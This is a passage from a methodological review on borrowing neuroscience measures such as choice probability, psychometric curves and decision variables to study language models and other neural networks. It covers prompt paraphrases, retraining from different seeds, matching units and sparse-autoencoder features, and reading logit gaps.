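Differences between texts can also be mistaken for trial-to-trial variability in other analyses borrowed from neuroscience. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) adapts one such test from brain recordings. The test concerns only access consciousness, meaning whether information is available for a system to report and use. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes available throughout the brain in an all-or-none step. Responses to a barely detectable stimulus should therefore fall into two groups across trials, even though the stimulus stays the same.

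Researchers had tested this prediction with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, while 20 people listened for a vowel in noise. They compared a two-state model of the responses with a graded model, in which responses vary along a continuum. In the language-model version, the stimulus is a text with up to eight clues about an unnamed concept, and the response is the output of a linear decoder applied to one layer. Because the weights are fixed, all variation in the response at a given number of clues must come from the text, including the concept, the surrounding passage, and the choice and position of the clues.

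The graded model for the human data has a single threshold, the stimulus strength at which the average response is halfway up its range. This is a problem when concepts have different thresholds. Suppose every concept's response rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but half the concepts have a threshold of two clues and the other half six. With a moderately steep rise, four clues would produce a response of about 0.95 for the first half and 0.05 for the second. The pooled responses would then form two groups, although no single concept has two states.

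To find out how often this would make the test produce a wrong result, van Rooyen simulated datasets in which responses varied smoothly, 1,000 at each of twelve settings. Using the models from the human study unchanged, the test wrongly indicated two states in 989 of the 12,000 datasets. Of these errors, 651 occurred at the setting where concepts differed most in their thresholds, and 337 at the setting where they differed most in the spread of their responses. No errors occurred at settings without differences between concepts.

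The adapted version allowed for these differences and made no such errors in the same 12,000 datasets. It also detected two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them. However, its nominal 95% uncertainty intervals were too narrow at six of the twelve settings, where fewer than 90% of them contained the average estimate. At the worst setting, only 22% did.

The simulations show how differences between items can produce a false result, but not how often this would happen with a real model. They didn't use a language model, and van Rooyen cautions that 989 out of 12,000 is not a general error rate because it depends on the chosen settings. The adapted version also had an advantage, since all of the smoothly varying data came from types of model that it could fit.

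The study treats concepts as the sample, in place of the human study's participants. Experiments that pool paraphrases of one question should likewise treat the wordings as the sample. Choosing the wrong unit can produce many false positives. In earlier simulations that van Rooyen cites, tests that treated participants as a random sample but ignored the sampling of stimuli rejected a true null hypothesis up to 60% of the time.

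### How much paraphrasing changes answers

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured how wording affects models that grade other models' answers. The study tested five models on 12 datasets, using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each grading task. The temperature was close to zero, so sampling contributed almost no variation. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

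In one study, repeating the same prompt gave a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.89. Changing the wording gave an average kappa of 0.40 across models and tasks, although the paper also reports a lower overall figure of 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80. The effect of rewording varied between tasks, with an average kappa of 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence and 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a dialogue.

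Subasic and colleagues also repeated a single prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which gave a kappa of 0.39. Rewording and sampling therefore reduced agreement by about the same amount, although only rewording changes the units' activity before the model starts to answer.

The size of the wording effect differs widely between studies. In *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the novelty of models' descriptions of alien creatures, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. It was the most sensitive model, and each rewording's average came from only ten responses, so some of the difference may be sampling noise. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three wordings of a prompt asking a model to act as a study participant. Scores differed by up to 13.3 percentage points between wordings,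 but in every comparison they differed more between four designs for the simulated participant. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that prompts accounted for little of the variance, even though its three types of prompt differed in strategy as well as wording.

Researchers who collect only one response to each wording can't separate the effect of the wording from sampling noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares relying on single responses to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were the whole population. With single responses, researchers attribute some of the sampling noise to the prompt and so overestimate its effect.

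One solution is to measure sampling variability and prompt variability separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one wording with ten random seeds to estimate the first, then 30 wordings at temperature zero to estimate the second. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the law of total variance to divide the variance in results into parts due to item difficulty, the prompt, and variation between runs. It treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit.

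A model's answers can also be consistent across runs of one prompt but change when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found this when models selected genes from the results of an experiment. Repeated runs of each prompt gave very similar selections, but two similar prompts gave different selections from identical data. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the instructions.

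Rewording the prompt sometimes barely affects the units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activations into feature directions. In a task about whether a question was answerable, five versions of the prompt made little difference to these features or to classifiers trained on the activations. Paraphrases like these would provide little variation for a same-trial design.

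### Controlling for wording

An obvious precaution is to check that all the paraphrases mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, which requires the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. These conditions are stricter than they may seem. In one pair of prompts that Subasic and colleagues used, the model had to judge whether a response was "understandable" under one prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the other. A grader could reasonably think a clumsy response met only the first standard.

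*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. The researchers had a model rewrite 285 prompts and told it to keep details such as the objects, numbers and order of the options. They discarded any version that either of two judges rejected, which left 262. They then read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes in meaning.

Preserving the meaning doesn't increase the within-prompt covariance. The unit in the earlier example would still have a pooled CP of 0.80 even if prompts A and B were perfect synonyms. Close paraphrases don't guarantee stable answers either. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, human raters gave pairs of prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, and a standard measure of semantic similarity averaged 0.93. But agreement between answers was no higher for more similar prompts (r = −0.11, p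 = 0.157).

Crossing wording with content gives more protection. The experimenter asks every question in every wording, then subtracts each wording's average across questions from both the unit's activation and the decision variable. Suppose a unit responds to polite phrasing, and polite phrasing adds 0.5 to the logit for "yes" on every question. With paraphrases of a single question, the unit and the answer would appear related. Subtracting the wording averages removes this relation.

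Asking 40 questions in the same ten wordings gives 400 activations for each unit. After the experimenter subtracts the average for each wording and each question, 351 of these values can still vary freely, compared with nine for ten wordings of a single question. If the unit still correlates with the decision variable, the two respond similarly to particular combinations of wording and content. That is harder to explain by a general cue such as politeness, but it is still tuning. The unread copy in the three-unit network would pass this test because its activation matches the first unit's for every text.

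A related design in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines ten sentence templates with 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, each in the singular and plural, to make 32,000 prompts. Switching the subject between singular and plural requires a different verb form, while switching the distractor does not. Researchers can therefore compare a change that should affect the answer with a similar one that should not, across the same wordings.

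Experimenters can also use regression to remove measured features of the wording, such as its length or politeness, but they may leave out the important one. Adding too many features will remove all the variation between wordings, since with ten wordings, nine independent features are enough to predict each unit's ten activations exactly. There may also be no obvious feature to remove. Subasic and colleagues identified six ways their prompts differed, such as the role given to the model and the phrasing of the instructions, but none consistently improved agreement across models.

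Testing on new paraphrases helps to rule out chance. If an experimenter selects 41 unrelated units for their strong correlations across ten wordings, on average only about 0.2 of them will have an equally strong correlation in the same direction across ten new ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate templates and words for selecting features and for testing them. But a unit that responds reliably to the same aspects of wording as the answer does will also pass this test, whether or not the answer depends on that unit.

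### When wording is the subject of the study

Paraphrases are the right source of variation when an experiment is meant to measure whether a result depends on wording. For example, an experimenter may want to know whether a feature direction represents the correctness of an answer or only its writing style.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests how rewording affects a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. It writes each answer in five forms, such as alone or after "To be precise". The variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between forms of the same answer. The paper also trains a classifier on the original answers to some questions and evaluates it on paraphrased answers to others. This is good evidence that short introductory phrases don't explain the result. However, the five forms leave the answer itself almost unchanged, so more thorough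 rewriting might have a larger effect.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* likewise limits its claim of robustness to the kind of rewrites it tested. A result based on paraphrases is easier to interpret if the researcher specifies the range of wordings they represent, such as questions that users ask or small variations on one template. The number of wordings is then the sample size, and the correlation between a unit and the answer measures how closely the two vary together across that range.

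## Training the network again from another random seed

An experimenter can also train several copies of a network from different random seeds, give each copy the same input, and treat the copies as repeated trials. Both the activations and the answers will vary across copies, so choice probability (CP) seems measurable, although the copies differ in more ways than repeated trials do.

### What a training seed changes

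A new training seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, while the architecture, the dataset and settings such as the learning rate stay the same. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose training became unstable. Individual answers were less consistent, and on two sets of science questions, agreement between models trained from different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5 at the end of training.

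Even a tiny change to one weight can make trained networks differ nearly as much as a change of seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes two networks trained from the same seed, except that one weight in one network was multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test cases, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order also produced about as much variation as changing every source of randomness.

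An experimenter therefore can't adjust the amount of this variability as they would with noise. The closest substitute is to choose when in training the copies separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks identically except for one small disturbance, and found that the same disturbance had much less effect when it came later in training. Copies that separate late will probably keep similar units in the same positions, but they also show less of the variation that a new seed would produce.

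### Why a copy resembles another subject

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. Each copy classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly. To compare what the copies had learned, Mehrer and colleagues showed each one the same 1,000 images and measured how much its activations differed between every pair of images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. They then correlated these distances between copies and squared the correlations.

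The copies were very similar in the first layer, but in the last layer they shared 44% of the variance in their distances, about as much as networks trained on separate sets of images from the same categories. The lowest figure was 71% for a second architecture and 62% for AlexNet. Most of the disagreement concerned individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category before computing distances, the copies of the original classifier shared 88% of the variance in the last layer. Training had apparently determined how the categories were arranged, but much of the arrangement within each category depended on the random seed.

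Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on groups of them. Neuroscientists already keep individuals separate when they measure choice probability (CP). Britten and colleagues recorded neurons from four monkeys but calculated each neuron's CP from the choices of the monkey it belonged to.

Repeated trials on one network use the same readout weights, but copies trained from different seeds have different readout weights. If a unit is more active in copies that choose A, the copies may differ in what they learned to detect, in how they use the unit, or in both.

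### Why unit 17 has no counterpart at position 17

Before asking that question, an experimenter has to decide which units to compare. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering the units in a layer, along with their outgoing weights, produces an equivalent network. For example, swapping the first two units of the three-unit network gives a copy with activations of 2, 1 and 1 and readout weights of 0.5, 1 and 0. The copy makes exactly the same decisions, but its first unit corresponds to the original's second.

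Ordinary training does not favour any order of the units in a layer. If the units are all initialised from the same distribution and have the same kinds of connections, every position in the layer has the same relation to the choice across an unlimited number of seeds. A correlation for "unit 17" would then differ from one for unit 18 only by chance, because the number identifies only a position in a list. The experimenter must match the units between copies before the unit–choice correlation across copies is defined.

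Networks can differ in more than the order of their units. *Measured or Real?* (2026) notes that rotating the activations in a network's last feature layer, and rotating the output weights to match, leaves every logit unchanged. A combination of many units in the rotated network may then play the role that one unit played in the original. Rotation preserves the distances between activation patterns, so Mehrer and colleagues could compare whole layers without matching any units, but correlating single units requires matching them first.

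### Matching individual units

The most direct method is to run the same inputs through both copies and pair units whose activations correlate. Li and colleagues did this with four versions of AlexNet. They first paired each unit with its best match, allowing several units to share a partner, and then looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

Correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst matches to near 1 for the best. One-to-one pairing often made poor matches worse. For example, if one copy uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth unit must be paired with one that is almost unrelated.

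Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used 100 million tokens of text to look for matching neurons among five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. Because the best of many candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation achieved with random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an average correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline, compared with 4.2% in the small model.

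These neurons also tend to have larger weights than most, and they are active on fewer inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five copies, reports that removing such neurons substantially increased prediction error, so they matter to the network. But a between-copy analysis limited to them would leave out nearly all of the layer.

Matching neurons may not be easier in larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted neurons in different families of models that were each other's best match. The number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons would give three to five times as many matches, so the matched share would fall by at least half. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the procedure alone can't account for the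 result.

An experimenter can also match units by their weights. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes several ways of reordering one network's units to line up with another's. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that weight matching requires no data because it looks for the order that makes the two networks' weights overlap most, so it avoids selecting units by their responses. However, the overlap includes outgoing weights, so the method favours pairs with similar readouts, which is a problem if the experimenter wants to know whether the readouts are similar.

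### Matching feature directions

In a language model, the units may be feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, also called a dictionary. Training the dictionary also starts from random weights, which adds a second seed. Most studies of whether features recur keep the language model fixed and retrain only the dictionary, so they measure how consistently dictionary training finds the same features in one model, not how features differ between copies of the model.

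In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature recurred in 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features recurred in nearly all of them and 10% in almost none.

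Other reported match rates vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched across dictionary seeds. Two features counted as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93.3%, but for a dictionary of just 15 features.

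The matching rule probably explains only part of this range, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million.

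A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well even if its features are not reproducible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that dictionaries trained with limited computing power could appear to have converged, judging by reconstruction, while the similarity between their features was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

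Features that don't recur individually may still belong to a subspace that does. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable features from different dictionaries covered similar subspaces, so different combinations of directions described much the same activity. For these features, a correlation between the choice and the whole subspace should be more reproducible than one between the choice and any single direction.

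Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models at once, so that a feature has the same index in all of them. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes such a dictionary, in which 27,514 of 32,768 features were active in at least two models. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns that joint training favours features that look shared, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the training error more than one that helps reconstruct only one.

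The standard version of these joint dictionaries also has a drawback for a same-trial design because it averages the signals from the two copies before calculating a feature's activation, so both receive the same value. To test whether the activation varies with a copy's choice, an experimenter would have to calculate it separately for each copy.

### How matching can build in the correlation

Matching units across copies by their responses can guarantee that the matched unit correlates with its own copy's choice. Suppose a unit in the first copy has a correlation of 0.9 with that copy's decision variable across a set of images, and is matched to a unit in the second copy whose responses to the same images correlate with its own at 0.9. Suppose also that the two copies' decision variables correlate at 0.9, because both copies were trained on the same task.

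The matched unit's correlation with the second copy's decision variable then can't be lower than 0.22, however the second copy uses the unit. (A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8°, so three such mismatches can separate the unit from the decision variable by at most 77.5°, which has a cosine of 0.22.) If the three mismatches are unrelated, the correlation will be 0.9³, or 0.73. The experimenter might report that the unit predicts the choice in both copies, even though the matching procedure ensured this result.

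As with paraphrases, testing the pair on new inputs rules out chance matches but not shared tuning. To remove the shared tuning, the experimenter can average the activation and the decision variable across copies for each new input, then subtract each average from the individual copies' values. The remaining differences show whether copies in which the unit is unusually active also have an unusually high decision variable.

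### When copies and trials give opposite signs

Even with perfect matching, this between-copy correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation within every copy. Suppose three copies process the same input, and each has a decision variable d = w × r with a threshold of 2, where r is the activation of one matched unit and w is its readout weight.

| Copy | Average r | w | Average d | Change in d when r rises by 0.1 |
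|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | +0.03 |

If the experimenter adds a little noise to the unit, r and d rise and fall together in each copy, so the choice correlation (CC) within each copy is 1. The correlation between the copies' average r and average d is −1, because copies with a more active unit have a smaller weight on it. Pooling equal numbers of runs from all three copies, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, gives a correlation of −0.95.

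Pooling the runs also reverses CP. CP is 1 for the second copy, the only one that makes both choices, but 0.11 in the pooled runs, because most pairs compare an A choice from a low-activation copy to a B choice from a high-activation copy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The covariance between copies has two parts:

cov(r, d) = w̄ × var(r) + cov(r, (w − w̄) × r)

Here w̄ is the average readout weight. The first part, +0.96 in this example, is the covariance that differences in activation would produce if every copy had the same readout. The second part, −1.63, comes from differences in the readout. The total is −0.67.

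In real networks, activations and weights probably compensate for each other to some extent. If a unit's activation function sets negative values to zero, doubling all its incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Training on the same task constrains the output much more tightly than it constrains the balance between incoming and outgoing weights. If the compensation were exact, every copy would have the same d and the between-copy correlation would be undefined, even though the unit completely determined d in each copy.

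### Repeating the analysis in each copy

Retraining can show whether a result from one network holds for others trained in the same way. The experimenter chooses a source of variability, such as noise on one layer, and runs the full same-trial analysis separately in each trained network. The sample size is the number of networks.

Many of the resulting quantities can be compared across copies without matching units, such as the highest CC in a layer, the number of units with a CC above 0.1, or the depth at which such units first appear. CC is more practical than CP here because the same input may be near the threshold in one copy and far from it in another, as in the example above.

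Some of the spread in CC across copies will be measurement error. With 1,000 noisy passes per copy, a small CC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the measured CCs have a standard deviation of 0.05 across copies, subtracting the error variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.04. More passes per copy would reduce this error, but a better estimate of how much the networks differ would require more copies.

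*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies this approach to attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. It examines how heads come to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, repeating the same analysis on nine copies of Pythia-14M at 154 points during training.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four copies of a language model trained from different random seeds. Plots of their internal structure looked very similar overall, but one structure, called the spacing fin, went through a stage of development in two copies and skipped it in the other two. Averaging over the four copies would have hidden this difference.

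Reporting the result for each copy, or at least the number of copies that show the effect, avoids that problem. Rafiei and colleagues, for example, reported that pressure to respond quickly reduced accuracy on easy images in 54 of 60 copies of RTNet. If the units are dictionary features, the experimenter should also retrain the dictionary several times for each copy, so that unstable features are not mistaken for differences between the networks.

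## Reading graded output probabilities instead of repeating trials

Neuroscientists measure how strongly a stimulus favours one answer by repeating the stimulus and counting the animal's choices. In a network, the logit gap from one forward pass gives the probability that sampling would produce each answer, so an experimenter doesn't need to run the same input again. But repeated trials in an animal also show how a neuron's response varies around its average, and output probabilities contain no information about that.

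### The logit gap as a decision variable

The sign of the gap shows which answer scores higher, but its size may not measure the strength of the evidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does on four models that accept images. The models judged which of two noise patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was angular or round. To make the gap vary, the experimenters generated many images at each level of difficulty, changing only details such as the noise pattern or a shape's position.

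In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the average gap rose roughly linearly with stimulus strength. Among images of equal difficulty, the model was right more often when the gap was larger. When the model was wrong, the gap was smaller for easier images. A simple decision model predicts this last pattern. If the decision variable is stimulus strength plus some variation, the variation will rarely push an easy stimulus across the threshold, and when it does, the decision variable will usually land only slightly past it.

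Kumaran and colleagues found the error pattern in all but one of the combinations of model and simple visual task they analysed. It was also missing when two of the models answered questions about blurred scenes, although larger gaps still went with correct answers. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the simple model makes no clear prediction for that task. The evidence that the gap acts as a decision variable is strong for simple two-way judgements and more tentative for complex questions.

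### Psychometric curves from single passes

A psychometric curve plots how often an observer makes a choice against the strength of the stimulus. *Psychlab* (2018) described how to measure such curves for artificial agents so that researchers could compare them with human ones. To draw one from probabilities, the experimenter runs each stimulus once and converts d, the network's output for choice A minus its output for choice B, into a probability with the softmax formula, P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where T is the temperature.

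If the experimenter samples answers instead, the choice rate after n runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability. The table gives the number of runs needed to reduce the standard error to 0.01, assuming the logit gap equals the stimulus strength and the temperature is 1.

| Stimulus strength | Probability of choice A | Sampled runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1,050 |
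| −1 | 0.27 | 1,966 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1,966 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1,050 |

Five forward passes therefore replace about 8,500 sampled runs, and the five probabilities have no sampling error. Rare answers require even more sampled runs. An experimenter would need about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked language models for a random whole number, calculated the probability of every possible answer, and checked calculated probabilities against sampled replies. For one small model, the calculated probability of giving a valid number was 0.150, and 5,000 sampled replies gave 0.144, a difference of a little over one standard error. The calculated probabilities depend on the hardware. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the probabilities usually differed slightly,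 though the most likely number was the same in 96% of conditions.

Some providers don't reveal probabilities, so sampling is the only option. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could get probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but none from several other models, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0.

Testing a network on many different stimuli at each strength can also produce a psychometric curve. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) used this approach with a network that judged which of two charts showed the stronger correlation. The study simulated 100 participants by generating new charts for each, fitted a curve to the network's binary choices, and took the difference in correlation that gave 75% correct answers as the threshold. The thresholds were close to human ones.

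These two kinds of curve measure different things. Suppose that at one stimulus strength, the gap between the network's scores for A and B averages 1 across images, with a standard deviation of 2. For an image with exactly the average gap, sampling at temperature 1 gives A with probability 0.73. Across all the images, the network chooses A on 69% if it always takes the higher-scoring answer, and on 65% if it samples an answer for each image. The slope of the curve for an image with the average gap depends on the temperature. When the network always takes the higher-scoring answer, the slope across images depends on how much the images vary, and when it samples, the slope depends on both. The number of images limits the precision of both curves across images, even if the experimenter knows the probability for each image exactly.

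### Why a noiseless unit has a threshold of zero

A neurometric curve shows how well an observer could discriminate the same stimuli from a single neuron's activity. At each stimulus strength, the experimenter records the neuron's responses to two opposite stimuli, such as leftward and rightward motion, and calculates the area under the ROC curve. Neuroscientists often compare the strength at which this area reaches a fixed value, such as 0.75, with the animal's threshold.

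This comparison fails in a fixed network. If a unit's activation is always 1.001 for one stimulus and 1.000 for the other, an observer who knows both values can tell the stimuli apart every time. The area under the ROC curve is 1 for any difference the computer can represent, so the threshold is effectively zero, and a barely tuned unit scores as well as a strongly tuned one.

Salinas (2004), in *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps*, found the same problem in a simulated network that judged whether a bar was tilted left or right. Without noise, the neurometric curve from the network's output was a step function with a threshold of zero. With noise in the first layer, it became the usual S-shaped curve, with a threshold of about 1.5°. Larger networks had lower thresholds because they averaged out more of the noise.

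An experimenter can avoid a threshold of zero by assuming a noise level. *Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains the inverted-U relationship* (2024), a study of the auditory cortex, gives the standard measure of a single cell's sensitivity, d′. It is the difference between the cell's average responses to two stimuli, divided by the pooled standard deviation of those responses. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ for both stimuli, this becomes

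d′ = Δr/σ

where Δr is the difference between the average activations. For a fixed network, a forward pass on each stimulus gives Δr, but the experimenter has to choose σ.

Suppose that when stimulus strength rises by 1, a unit's activation rises by 0.2 and the logit gap rises by 1. Two opposite stimuli of strength s produce activations that differ by 0.4s. With normally distributed noise, the area under the ROC curve reaches 0.75 when this difference is 0.95σ, so the unit's threshold is about 2.4σ. The network answers correctly on 75% of sampled runs when the logit gap is T × ln 3, so its threshold is about 1.1T. The table shows the unit's threshold divided by the network's. A value below 1 means the unit appears more sensitive than the whole network.

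| Assumed noise σ | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 4.34 | 2.17 | 1.09 |

The experimenter can make this unit look almost ten times as sensitive as the network, or less than a quarter as sensitive, without changing any weights. Comparisons between units are safer if every unit has the same σ, because the noise level then cancels. But the ranking still depends on the type of noise. If one unit's activation rises from 1 to 1.2 and another's from 10 to 11, the second unit is five times as sensitive as the first under equal noise, but only about half as sensitive if the noise is proportional to activation.

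Neurons have measurable noise, but comparing them with behaviour can still be ambiguous. Wohrer and Machens point out that a population's sensitivity depends on how many neurons an observer reads and for how long. Different combinations of neuron number and reading time can match the animal's accuracy equally well, so a match doesn't show which combination the animal uses.

### Taking the spread from the stimuli

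If the stimuli themselves vary, the experimenter can measure σ instead of assuming it. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence* (Green, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how the tilt of a striped patch becomes evidence for a decision. People first judged small tilts of 0.4° to 2.4°, and their sensitivity (d′) rose linearly with tilt, by about 0.78 per degree. Other people judged tilts of 7° to 42° in faint, noisy patches. Their sensitivity stopped rising at about 14°, although accuracy was only between 69% and 79%.

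Green and colleagues trained 30 copies of each of three small image network designs to judge tilt, and tested them on 1,000 noisy patches for every tilt and direction. The networks' performance also rose linearly for small tilts and plateaued for large ones. To find out why, the researchers examined the activations behind the networks' decisions. As small tilts increased, the average activations for left and right moved further apart. For large tilts, the averages stopped separating. The standard deviation within each group didn't change in either range.

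This is an advantage over experiments with people, where a change in d′ could come from a stronger signal or from less noise. The human experiments also differed in contrast, visual noise and reference angle, so the range of tilts may not fully explain why their results differed. Both network tests used the same contrasts and noise levels, so differences between their results are easier to attribute to the range of tilts.

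The standard deviation in the networks came from the varying stimuli, so the sensitivity values depend on both the networks and that set of images. This may be one reason the shape of the curve is more informative than its height. The networks were considerably more accurate than people on the same stimuli, and their sensitivity peaked at about 7°, then dipped before levelling off.

### Correlating decision variables across stimuli

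Correlating a unit's activation with the logit gap across stimuli measures shared tuning, not a choice correlation (CC), because each stimulus provides only one activation and one logit gap. As with input noise, the unread unit in the three-unit network can correlate strongly with the decision variable.

Measuring shared tuning is a reasonable way to test whether two systems treat stimuli alike. Qian and colleagues designed decision variable correlation, a four-step method, for this purpose.

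1. Take two categories of image, such as cats and dogs, and reduce each system's responses to the same number of dimensions.
2. Find the direction that best separates the categories in each system. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable.
3. Correlate the two systems' decision variables image by image within each category, so that the difference between categories can't produce the correlation.
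4. Split each system's neurons or units into two halves and correlate their decision variables. Use these correlations to correct for measurement noise, which would otherwise make the systems seem less alike.

They applied it to recordings from two monkeys that viewed 3,200 images of objects. The monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at about 0.57. Across 43 image classifiers, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and more accurate classifiers tended to match the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). Training on larger datasets didn't improve the match (average 0.24), and neither did training to resist adversarial attacks (average 0.27).

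The neural responses were averages over 50 repeats, which removed most of the trial-to-trial fluctuation that a same-trial design needs. The monkeys viewed the images passively, so the decision variables came from the best linear readout, not the animals' decisions. The result is therefore evidence that monkeys and accurate classifiers represent these images differently, though the comparison between animals is less certain because there were only two monkeys.

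Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers with their activations. The study gave a model one person's answers to a questionnaire, such as a personality test, and had it predict that person's answers to six others. It repeated this for 272 people and calculated how strongly the traits correlated. A slope of 1 means these correlations were as strong as in the human data, and a higher slope means the model exaggerated them. This is not the slope of a psychometric curve, because "psychometric" here refers to psychological questionnaires.

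The models' answers gave slopes between 0.52 and 1.53. Hsu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict questionnaire responses from the activations just before each answer. The probe's predictions gave slopes between 1.38 and 1.77 in all nine models tested. This might suggest that even small models exaggerate the correlations internally, but that their answers don't reflect this.

But the probe could produce high slopes by itself. On artificial data with a true slope of 1, the same fitting method gave slopes close to 1 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot. Estimates of this inflated slope ranged from 1.11 to 1.48 across the nine models. Subtracting them from the measured slopes left between −0.09 and 0.66, so the probe results for some models may come entirely from the fitting method. The correction is approximate because the noise estimates came from a different analysis.

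Rounding the probe's predictions to whole numbers, like the answers on a questionnaire, reduced the average slope from 1.60 to 0.71, below the 1.01 for the models' own answers. Researchers who compare a continuous internal measure with discrete choices should check how much of the difference comes from the format.

### Finding all of an answer's probability

In a language model, several tokens can express the same answer. Suppose the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.30, "yes" with 0.15 and "No" with 0.35. A comparison of "Yes" with "No" favours "No", although the model is more likely to answer yes. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, avoids this by adding up the probabilities of four tokens for each answer before taking logarithms:

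d = log(total probability of A tokens) − log(total probability of B tokens)

In the example, this changes the gap from −0.15 to 0.25. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) does the equivalent with logits, combining the different tokens that can represent a digit.

The gap is also more informative than the probability when one answer is very unlikely. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59% of the examples. Raising the gap from −6 to −5 raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.007. That change could look negligible, even though the evidence has shifted as much as when the gap rises from 0 to 1.

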